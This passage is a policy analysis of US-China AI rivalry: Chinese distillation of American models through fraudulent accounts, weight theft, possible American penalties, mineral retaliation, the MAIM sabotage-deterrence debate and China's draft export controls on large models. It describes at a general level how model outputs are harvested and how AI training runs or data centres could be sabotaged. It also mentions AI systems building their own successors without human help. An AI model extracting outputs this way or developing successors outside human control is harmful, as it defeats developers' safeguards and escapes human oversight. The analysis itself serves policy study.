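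For its November article, Reuters read more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one 2024 paper, university researchers in Shanghai chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make cheap models for factories, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the capability gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

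Beijing has publicly denied the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called those made in April "pure slander". In September, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to its own efforts, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a fuller defence in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, arguing that the legal status of distillation is ambiguous and that American companies have used similar methods on each other.

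The officials in Chengdu conceded more, accepting that some collecting might count as theft. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organized collection begins. They may just want to know what Beijing will allow, but the question suggests that they expect the dispute to harm them. It has done them little harm so far, and as of early December 2026 Washington does not appear to have penalized any of the six companies for distillation.

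### How much does distillation tell us about stolen weights?

Washington might react much more strongly to a theft of weights than to distillation, because a distilled model can't do everything the original can. The law on weights is also clearer. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, and even the three American agencies accept it as a legitimate research technique when nobody abuses it. Just Security argues that the fraudulent accounts might break the law on computer intrusion, but doubts whether a model's answers qualify as trade secrets, a description that fits secret weights far better. American developers also trained their own models on text from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, which led Elon Musk to call Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and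 that creating thousands of fake accounts is worse than scraping. If someone stole a developer's weights, the developer would not need to win this argument first.

Weight theft would be harder to prove than distillation, however. Every distilled answer passes through the developer's service, which leaves the developer with records of accounts, payments and requests. A skilled intelligence service might copy weights without leaving comparable evidence, and Washington might then not know whom to punish. The American response to distillation was mild, and stolen weights would probably cause more anger, but the culprits in the distillation dispute were unusually easy to name.

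Retaliating in kind, by distilling Chinese models, would achieve almost nothing, whether the models are open or closed. American developers could download Kimi K3, which is already winning customers in the United States, and question it on their own machines without an account that Moonshot could block. They could also distil the models that ByteDance and Alibaba keep closed, but most of those are weaker than their own.

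The closest thing to a response in the same field is defensive. In their advisory, the three agencies suggested that American developers could secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This would make distillation less profitable, but it would also give worse answers to any honest customer wrongly suspected. It would not affect a thief who had copied the weights.

### Five possible penalties

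A penalty for stealing weights would therefore have to come from another area, such as chips, trade or sanctions. It would have to hurt whoever decides whether to steal, and Washington would have to be holding it in reserve. Washington would also have to be able to withstand the harm to the United States and be willing to withdraw the penalty if China stopped stealing.

| Penalty | Who suffers most | In use by December 2026? | Cost to America | Can Washington lift it in return for restraint? |
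|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Chinese AI developers, and through them Beijing | Yes, for other reasons | Lost sales and possible loss of minerals | Legally yes, but at a high political price |
| Entity listing | One company | Yes, mostly for other reasons | Small | Yes |
| Financial sanctions | A company and its investors | Yes, against five small entities for AI theft | Small so far, but much larger against a leading developer | Yes |
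| Prosecution | Individuals within reach of American courts | Yes | Small | Rarely |
| Exclusion from the American market | Chinese exporters | Partly, for other reasons | Higher prices and fewer cheap models | Yes |

### Chips

Chip controls are the penalty that would hurt Beijing most, because it treats AI as a national project and Chinese developers are short of computing power. According to Uren, DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release.

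But America already imposes most of this penalty. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting Chinese companies that rent such chips in other countries. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) notes that this was the day Trump left to meet Xi.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a company headquartered in China access to computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of a more advanced model.

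A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would need more than seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates it took to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for a modest project, but it would struggle to keep up with developers that train larger models in a few months.

The rule also covers chips already delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre must get a licence if it later starts providing that much computing power to Chinese companies. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get one. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because Washington thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. Washington may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for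 instance by restricting their exports to America, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

Washington did not present any of this as a response to stolen AI secrets. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing controls. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, from the US government's broadcaster Voice of America, reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thought the rule was a reaction to a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. On either account, China would have faced the same rule even if its companies had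 never distilled or stolen anything.

Chip controls may even make theft more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers with too few chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query to an American model. Stolen weights would save far more computing, so a developer with enough chips to serve customers but too few to train a leading model has a strong reason to want them.

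Washington could offer to sell China more chips in return for restraint on theft, but its export controls on chips exist to slow Chinese AI. If America sold China its best chips in exchange for a promise not to steal, Chinese developers could use them to train models as good as American ones. American developers would keep their secrets but might lose the lead that makes those secrets valuable.

Older chips offer more room for a bargain. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, after previously refusing them as a rule. In November Trump still seemed keen to let American companies sell less advanced chips to China. If Chinese developers came to rely on these chips, the threat of losing them could deter theft.

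Congress may take this option away. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to rented computing power, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. A president who needed Congress to issue licences could not promise them to Xi. The controls also hurt companies in allied countries. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule, as BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports.

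### Blacklists

Companies need a licence to supply certain American goods and technology to foreign organizations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Just Security recommends adding DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the list and refusing nearly all licences to supply them. To list a company, officials legally need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. They could remove a company that stopped distilling and shut down its fake accounts.

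Z.ai's history gives reason to doubt that sanctions can deter distillation. The Commerce Department listed the company, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernize the Chinese military. According to the September advisory, Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. It also continued to release some of the best open-weight models. This shows that a company can keep distilling and competing after being listed, when it has less left to lose. It doesn't show that the threat of a listing fails, because Washington had not listed Z.ai for distillation.

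Listed companies have also got around the restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries within weeks and, in some cases, using chips in foreign data centres. The United States has a rule that automatically covers any company at least half owned by a listed one, but it suspended that rule until November 2026 as part of its trade truce with China. This concession weakens the blacklist as a way to protect model weights.

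A listing also does little direct harm to an intelligence agency. Beijing might restrain its spies to protect a company it valued, but if they stole the weights for military use, there might be no company that clearly deserved listing.

Trade diplomacy can delay listings too. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have put off restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department listed the company on 23 November, four days after Trump met Xi, according to Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The case concerned chips that may have gone to China illegally, not theft.

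### Sanctions and trials

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese organizations over the theft of AI secrets by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took documents about the company's chips and data centres. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the startup Ding founded. The others were MiraclePlus, an investment company that had bought shares in Zhisuan, and three related entities. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

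The sanctions came under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Washington had first used only in February, against a Russian dealer in stolen hacking tools. Under the text on GovInfo, the president "shall" impose at least five penalties from a list on any foreign entity officials have identified under the Act. Options include freezing the entity's property and adding it to the Entity List. This requirement should make the threat more credible, because it leaves a president less freedom to overlook a theft for the sake of a summit.

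But the five entities are small, and nothing suggests that losing American investors would trouble the people who direct Chinese espionage. The sanctions also came three and a half years after Ding's last uploads, in April 2023. If a government discounts the future by a tenth every six months, as in the earlier example, a penalty delayed that long has less than half the force of an immediate one.

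ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry still called the sanctions "egregious", promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The protest may mean that Beijing feared the precedent more than the harm, since the same law could apply to a much larger company that used stolen weights.

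Sanctions on a leading developer would do far more damage. Just Security would keep them as a last resort, after blacklisting and narrower sanctions had failed. Washington would freeze the developer's American property and cut it off from American business. Foreign companies that rented it computing power would risk sanctions themselves, so many would probably stop. The sanctions would also hurt businesses and governments abroad that had built their software around the developer's models.

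On 30 November the US government warned American companies that they may face seizures, fines or lawsuits in China if they obey American sanctions and export controls, the Swiss site cash.ch reports in *US-Regierung warnt vor höheren Risiken im China-Geschäft*. A bank or cloud company with large Chinese operations might therefore lobby against the sanctions meant to protect American AI.

Prosecution costs America less but reaches only individuals, and Ding's case has become a weaker warning since his conviction. According to ABC News, a judge has since thrown out the espionage counts, and Ding received only 12 months for stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. A year in prison might still deter an engineer from copying files but would do little to deter a ministry that had recruited him.

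Hackers who work from China are mostly safe from American courts until they travel. In the spring of 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors link to a Chinese hacking group called Silk Typhoon, after police arrested him while he was on holiday in Milan. Such arrests may make some people less willing to hack for the state. But they are hard to use in bargaining, because a government that drops charges against a hacker in return for a promise may never get the suspect back.

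### The American market

America could also ban Chinese companies from selling to Americans. Moonshot would then lose its American subscribers and perhaps the licence fees from large American companies that offer its open-weight model, K3, to their own customers. But the ban could not remove copies people have already downloaded. American businesses that chose K3 because it was cheap would have to pay more for another model, and they would complain to Congress well before the Chinese government objected.

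A smaller ban is easier to justify. The Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies, and restrictions on buying from them start in 2026 and 2027. In December 2025, some members of Congress asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek. But the list is meant for companies with military ties, so it is a suitable response to model theft only if the thief has such ties or works with a company that does.

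Exclusion from the wider American market would hurt China far more, because it would affect factories and jobs. But Washington is using that threat for other purposes. In November lawmakers were close to agreeing to ban Chinese cars, and the administration announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods in response to excess manufacturing capacity. If both take effect whether or not China steals model weights, neither will deter it from doing so.

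Lower tariffs would make a better reward. Trump and Xi have agreed on a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion worth of each other's goods, but no starting date had emerged by the time they met in Shenzhen. Washington could in principle make part of that reduction depend on China's restraint in AI espionage. China would then have something new to lose, and America would not have to sell it better chips. But the offer would have to be large enough to influence China, and American farmers and exporters who expected to benefit from the deal would not want to lose those benefits because of Chinese spying.

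### What China could withhold

The United States also has to be able to keep a penalty in place when China retaliates. American AI developers do little business in China, so Beijing cannot do much to them directly. Just Security predicts that it will restrict mineral exports instead.

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new chip controls. Companies use these minerals in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. After Trump announced high tariffs in April 2025, China began controlling exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other products. It widened those controls that October. Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended its ban on the three minerals and its newest rare earth controls for a year.

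American estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) help explain why this worked. In 2025 China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36 percent of its mined antimony. The United States also has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths from their ores, and only small reserves for a long supply cutoff.

China can still restrict its exports of critical minerals. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organization, says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and that China still bans sales to the American military. If Washington punished a theft by blacklisting DeepSeek, for example, Beijing could resume the suspended ban or take longer to approve licences, and it could probably delay licences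 without announcing anything.

China has other tools. It added 113 entities to its sanctions list in 2024 and 39 more parties in 2025, but most were defence companies that sell little to Chinese civilians, according to WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026). After the Busan meeting, China stopped enforcing its measures against five of the listed parties, so it too can lift a penalty as part of a bargain. In October 2026 it also proposed export controls on some AI technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

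China's mineral controls weaken every American threat to punish theft, because a president who fears losing gallium or rare earths may not carry it out. In the earlier example, China would hold back only if it expected theft to bring an extra loss of at least 9.1 a period. A trade penalty of 15 would be more than enough if it were certain, but otherwise it would deter theft only if Beijing thought the chance of its being imposed was at least 61 percent. Mineral controls helped persuade Washington to retreat in the 2025 trade war, so Chinese officials have some reason to put the chance lower than that.

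### Are chips and minerals a new pair of hostages?

China needs American chips, and America needs Chinese minerals, so each could hurt the other without stealing anything. Threatening to cut off these supplies is in some ways better than threatening to steal model weights. Both sides can see when shipments stop and can resume them later, whereas nobody can make a stolen model secret again.

The events of November 2026 show how the stand-off works. On 17 November, a day after the new chip rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised to cooperate more on AI and drug control but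 announced no breakthrough on chips or trade. On 24 November China extended its suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January 2027.

China therefore accepted a serious new restriction without restoring its rare earth controls, its strongest weapon, at least for now. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought that restoring them would wreck the truce. If Chinese leaders agree, fear of a renewed trade war held them back. But the threat of losing access to minerals did not stop America from issuing the chip rule. The two sides seem able to deter each other from ending the whole trade relationship but much less able to deter smaller moves, and stealing one model might look like a smaller move.

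Chips also have a weakness as a hostage that minerals mostly lack. America would like to keep advanced chips from China even if China never stole anything, so Beijing has little reason to believe that restraint would keep the supply open. Williamson describes the same problem with a daughter given as a hostage to hosts who would rather keep her. The timing in November can only have added to Beijing's doubt. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions just before he meets Xi. If Chinese officials come to expect new restrictions before every summit, they will see them as ordinary bargaining rather than a response to spying.

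Both governments already use these chokepoints to protect the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. A side that cut off supplies over stolen weights would have less left to threaten if the truce broke down, which is the problem of spare penalties described earlier. Trump and Xi also planned to meet four times in 2026, so there was nearly always an upcoming summit to protect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists meetings in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, with another due in Miami in December.

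Neither side has publicly tied its export controls to AI theft. China introduced its mineral controls in response to chip restrictions and tariffs. The United States said its chip controls were needed to keep advanced computing power from China. Its only known sanctions for AI theft involve neither chips nor minerals. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, as The Straits Times reported it, includes nothing about stolen AI secrets.

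Beijing may even regard a penalty for theft as a breach of the truce. On 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry listed American measures that it said violated the understanding between the two presidents. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that the list included both the November chip rule and the sanctions over Google's secrets. Washington saw those sanctions as a response to a proven crime, but the ministry said they had no factual basis and listed them alongside restrictions that had nothing to do with theft.

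A linked penalty can deter only if the other side knows what will trigger it. Washington could tell Beijing privately that it would lose, for example, its H200 licences or its share of the tariff cuts if stolen weights were traced to China, and would keep them as long as no theft came to light. The talks over renewing the truce would be an obvious time to do this. But Chinese officials would have to believe that Washington could identify the thief, would accept the loss of some minerals to punish him, and would not soon take the chips away for another reason.

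## Can the threat of sabotage replace it?

Washington could also threaten to sabotage the development of future Chinese models. Moonshot AI has published K3's weights, so they can't be stolen, but an attacker could still damage the data centres and power supply it needs for its next model, or interfere with the training itself. American developers are exposed in the same way. According to War on the Rocks, the consultancy Gladstone AI found in April 2025 that American data centres were vulnerable to sabotage, partly because they depend on Chinese parts. Iran has already attacked such buildings in war, bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

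Both countries therefore have data centres that can serve as this kind of hostage. Destroying one gives the attacker no model to use, but it slows the rival down, and the attacker may want that even if the rival has broken no promise.

### What is mutual assured AI malfunction?

The best-known proposal for using this threat relies on that wish. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang a founder of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if one country came close to having it alone, rivals would sabotage the project instead of waiting to see how that country used it. A government that foresaw this would have less reason to try to become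 the only one with superintelligence.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. A country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces.

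The sabotage would escalate in steps. MIRI, a research institute that would rather prevent advanced AI development altogether, lists them in *Refining MAIM* (2025): covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to go further.

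Hendrycks and colleagues include the theft of weights among these steps, so MAIM is not a plan to deter theft. A trailing country can steal weights to stop the leader from pulling too far ahead.

Either country could make the threat. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes how the United States might threaten cyberattacks if China took the lead, and how China or Russia might do the same to the United States. In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested military strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from being first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most tasks). OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that many critics called the idea reckless.

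### Would it stop a bid for dominance?

To stop a project in time, a government has to know about it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that counting chips and data centres can miss new algorithms, which may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Washington could also see chips stockpiled for a national cloud service, think they were part of a bid for superintelligence, and attack. China's open models don't help much, because they show what a developer finished some time ago, not what it is training now.

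Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage could push governments to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat but would need a believable threat to get them. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that MAIM is no worse than an uncontrolled race, but that doesn't show it would deter anyone.

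Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and no single advance clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a recursion, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could respond. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, so a developer could approach the line without intending to.

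Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. But this is weak evidence that vague threats work, because the United States has not been at war with a country that had both the means and an obvious reason to do so.

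Sabotage might fail. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could spread training across many sites or move it underground, and could rebuild whatever they lost. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have, according to MIRI. The institute also describes war games in which the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money a developer needs for the race. This is a good answer as long as training the best models takes huge numbers of chips in a few places.

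Uncertainty might also tempt a government to attack first. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to sabotage its project, so it tries to act first. In nuclear strategy, a first strike is most tempting when it could destroy the enemy's missiles. Wrecking a data centre would leave the victim's hackers and missiles intact, so the attacker would still have to expect retaliation. The temptation to sabotage first comes mainly from the fear that a rival is about to win. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep talking and, if talks fail, to begin with limited sabotage that signals alarm.

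Another criticism concerns what a government would gain by giving in. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that halting an AI programme costs a country essentially the same as having a rival sabotage it, because it loses the programme either way. Suppose the project is worth V if it succeeds, rivals stop it with probability p, and being stopped by them costs C more than giving up voluntarily. Continuing is better than giving up if

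(1 − p)V > pC.

If C is zero, any chance of success makes the project worth continuing. With V = 100 and p = 0.8, C has to be at least 25 to deter the project. The money spent before the attack would count towards C. But a government that expected to dominate the world might put V so high that only damage far beyond the project would deter that government. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even then, because the threat would force the country to spend more on protection and might steer it away from the most dangerous methods.

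### Could America use the same threat against a thief?

Sabotage would be even harder to use to deter theft. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm in response that the action isn't worth taking even if it succeeds. MAIM is meant to rely on denial, at least in its early steps. But once China had copied an American model, wrecking a data centre would not undo the theft, because China could keep other copies and run them elsewhere. Sabotage would then be mainly a punishment, which MIRI describes as usually less stable and more likely to escalate.

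Washington would also have to know who committed a theft before punishing it with sabotage, as it would before imposing a trade penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja can say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a dangerous project is a target whatever its owner has done before. But sabotage that punishes theft is retaliation, and an attack on Moonshot's data centre might hit a company that had never seen the stolen files.

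Sabotage is also hard to justify as a proportionate response to theft. Hendrycks and Khoja defend it as proportionate against a rival seeking total dominance, but stealing a model like GPT-5 would put a country some months ahead of the public. That lead is valuable but does not threaten America's survival. Other governments would probably regard an attack on a civilian data centre as a more serious offence than the theft.

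The damage would also have to be large. In the repeated game with L = 2, a single act of sabotage one period after the theft would have to lower China's payoff by about 91, as much as forfeiting the deposit would. That is nine times what China gains from six months of theft. Interfering with one training run would probably not do that much harm, since the developer could restart from a saved checkpoint. Destroying chips would do more, because American export controls make them hard for China to replace, but it would probably require a much more visible attack.

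America could instead do 9.1 of damage every six months for as long as the punishment lasted. But each covert attack could reveal how the attackers got in, and the victim would close that route. To keep doing the same damage, America would have to find new weaknesses or use more violent methods. A trade penalty such as an export ban doesn't have this problem, because it can stay in place without being imposed again.

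China could retaliate against American data centres. Anthropic, for example, would lose a great deal if its service stopped. Wildeford and Delaney write that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They mention this as a reason for China not to sabotage American AI, but China has nuclear weapons too, so an American president would have to consider how Beijing might respond.

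Automated defences could make a limited exchange harder to control. Experts in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University warned that one country's system might respond to suspicious activity on its own, and that the other country might mistake the response for a deliberate attack. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, their proposals include a hotline for AI incidents and a rule that only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has formally adopted these proposals.

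The threat of sabotage would be more credible if China stole a model that could run a recursion, because America might then fear for its security enough to take much greater risks. But America would have the same fear if China had trained such a model itself, so the threat would apply to how China used the model. It would give China little reason not to steal one, and no reason not to steal ordinary models.

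### Does stopping theft make sabotage more attractive?

Preventing theft could increase the danger of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing the best models. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would increase the risk of escalation under MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney don't draw this conclusion, but their view of China partly supports it. They think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind.

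The argument works in theory. Suppose China expects a harm H from falling behind, an attack on American AI would prevent that harm with probability p, and American retaliation would do China an average harm of E. China then gains by attacking if pH > E. Let p be 0.5 and E be 20. If theft keeps China close and H is only 10, an attack prevents an expected harm of 5 but brings 20 in retaliation. If better security raises H to 60, the attack prevents an expected harm of 30, so China gains by attacking.

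For now, though, better security would probably not raise H by that much, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders without any publicly proven theft of weights. The argument fits Russia much better than China, because Russia has little chance of building a leading model itself.

Theft would matter more during a recursion, when a lead of a few months could become decisive. But a stolen model would quickly go out of date, so the thief would have to keep stealing new versions or use the first one to start its own recursion, probably with fewer chips. Theft would therefore reassure a trailing country least during a recursion, when that country would have the most to fear.

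Security would also change which kinds of sabotage were possible. Measures that stop an insider or a hacker from copying weights should make it harder for them to corrupt a training run, so p would fall for covert attacks but not for missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Attacks might then become rarer but much more violent. For China, a missile strike on American soil would have an enormous E, so H would have to be enormous too.

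Leaving models easy to steal also doesn't reliably keep the peace. AI Frontiers notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead. If the US government discovered Chinese spies inside a leading developer, it might conclude that China was about to overtake the US and consider sabotage itself. A developer also can't easily leave its systems open to Chinese intelligence while keeping out criminal gangs, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves worry about rogue actors obtaining powerful AI.

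How America improves its security may matter more than whether it does. If it suddenly sealed off its best projects while moving towards automated research, Beijing could reasonably conclude that America was preparing to seek dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want projects to stay visible and vulnerable to sabotage, and advise against protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

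*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends almost the reverse, making American AI resilient enough to survive an attack. In the example above, if resilience cut p from 0.5 to 0.2, an attack would be worth only 12 to China even with H at 60, less than the 20 it would still lose by attacking. But China would be just as afraid of falling behind, and might respond by racing harder. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would therefore combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If those assurances convinced Beijing that an American lead would not threaten its survival, H would fall as well.

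## What changes if China stops publishing its strongest models?

If Chinese developers kept their best weights secret, the United States could threaten to steal them, a threat it lacks while the weights are public. During 2026 Chinese officials prepared rules that could lead to such secrecy, but the rules were apparently still a draft in early December, and Chinese developers were still publishing models.

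### From private meetings to a public draft

In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore. In May, Chinese legal experts met to discuss rules for open-source AI. Under their proposal, developers of basic tools would only have to notify the government, more advanced technologies would go through security reviews, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

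Commerce Ministry officials then met AI companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, cites three people who knew about the talks. Two said the talks covered limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of secret AI technology an offence under the national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was consulting companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

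*미국에 이어 중국도 AI 모델 제한 검토?*, an article in the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, suggests that Beijing changed its view of AI models after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best ones in June. That order may have strengthened the case for controls, but it can't have started the discussion, because the Manus decision and the legal experts' proposals came earlier.

Meanwhile, developers decided for themselves whether to publish weights. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's on 27 July, after both reports had appeared. Alibaba had already released flagship Qwen models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, without publishing their weights, and Beijing hadn't ordered it to withhold them. A customer who can't download a model has to pay Alibaba to use it.

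On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The restricted list is much longer than the prohibited one, according to CSET, an American research centre that translated the 2025 catalogue. Of the 40 proposed additions, 23 concern AI. Six of those would be prohibited and 17 would need an export licence.

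The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Akin still described the additions as a proposal on 20 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. But one part took effect immediately, so anyone exporting a listed technology must now register with the Commerce Ministry first.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, then completed open releases and licensed technology abroad, all within a week, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a 22 October commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary defended the new policy and did not name the models, so it is only modest evidence that registration doesn't restrict open releases.

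### Three ways for a model to qualify

The most important entry for model weights covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, or individual weights.
- Its capability is at a world-leading level, which the draft defines as a place in the global top ten.

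10²⁶ also appeared in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in a California law. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), which used Epoch AI's estimates. The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth as much computing.

The size test covers more models. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai have models near or above one trillion, so their next ones might qualify. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

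These models can be so large without taking much computing to train because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a small part of the model for each token (a word or piece of a word). The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so such a model would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all its parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

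The capability test is the vaguest. It refers to public rankings by mainstream testing organizations and large industrial platforms, but doesn't name any. A model could qualify on overall performance, performance in a specialized field, safety, training efficiency or usage. ChinaTalk notes that rankings often disagree, and that a popular but relatively weak model might qualify on usage alone.

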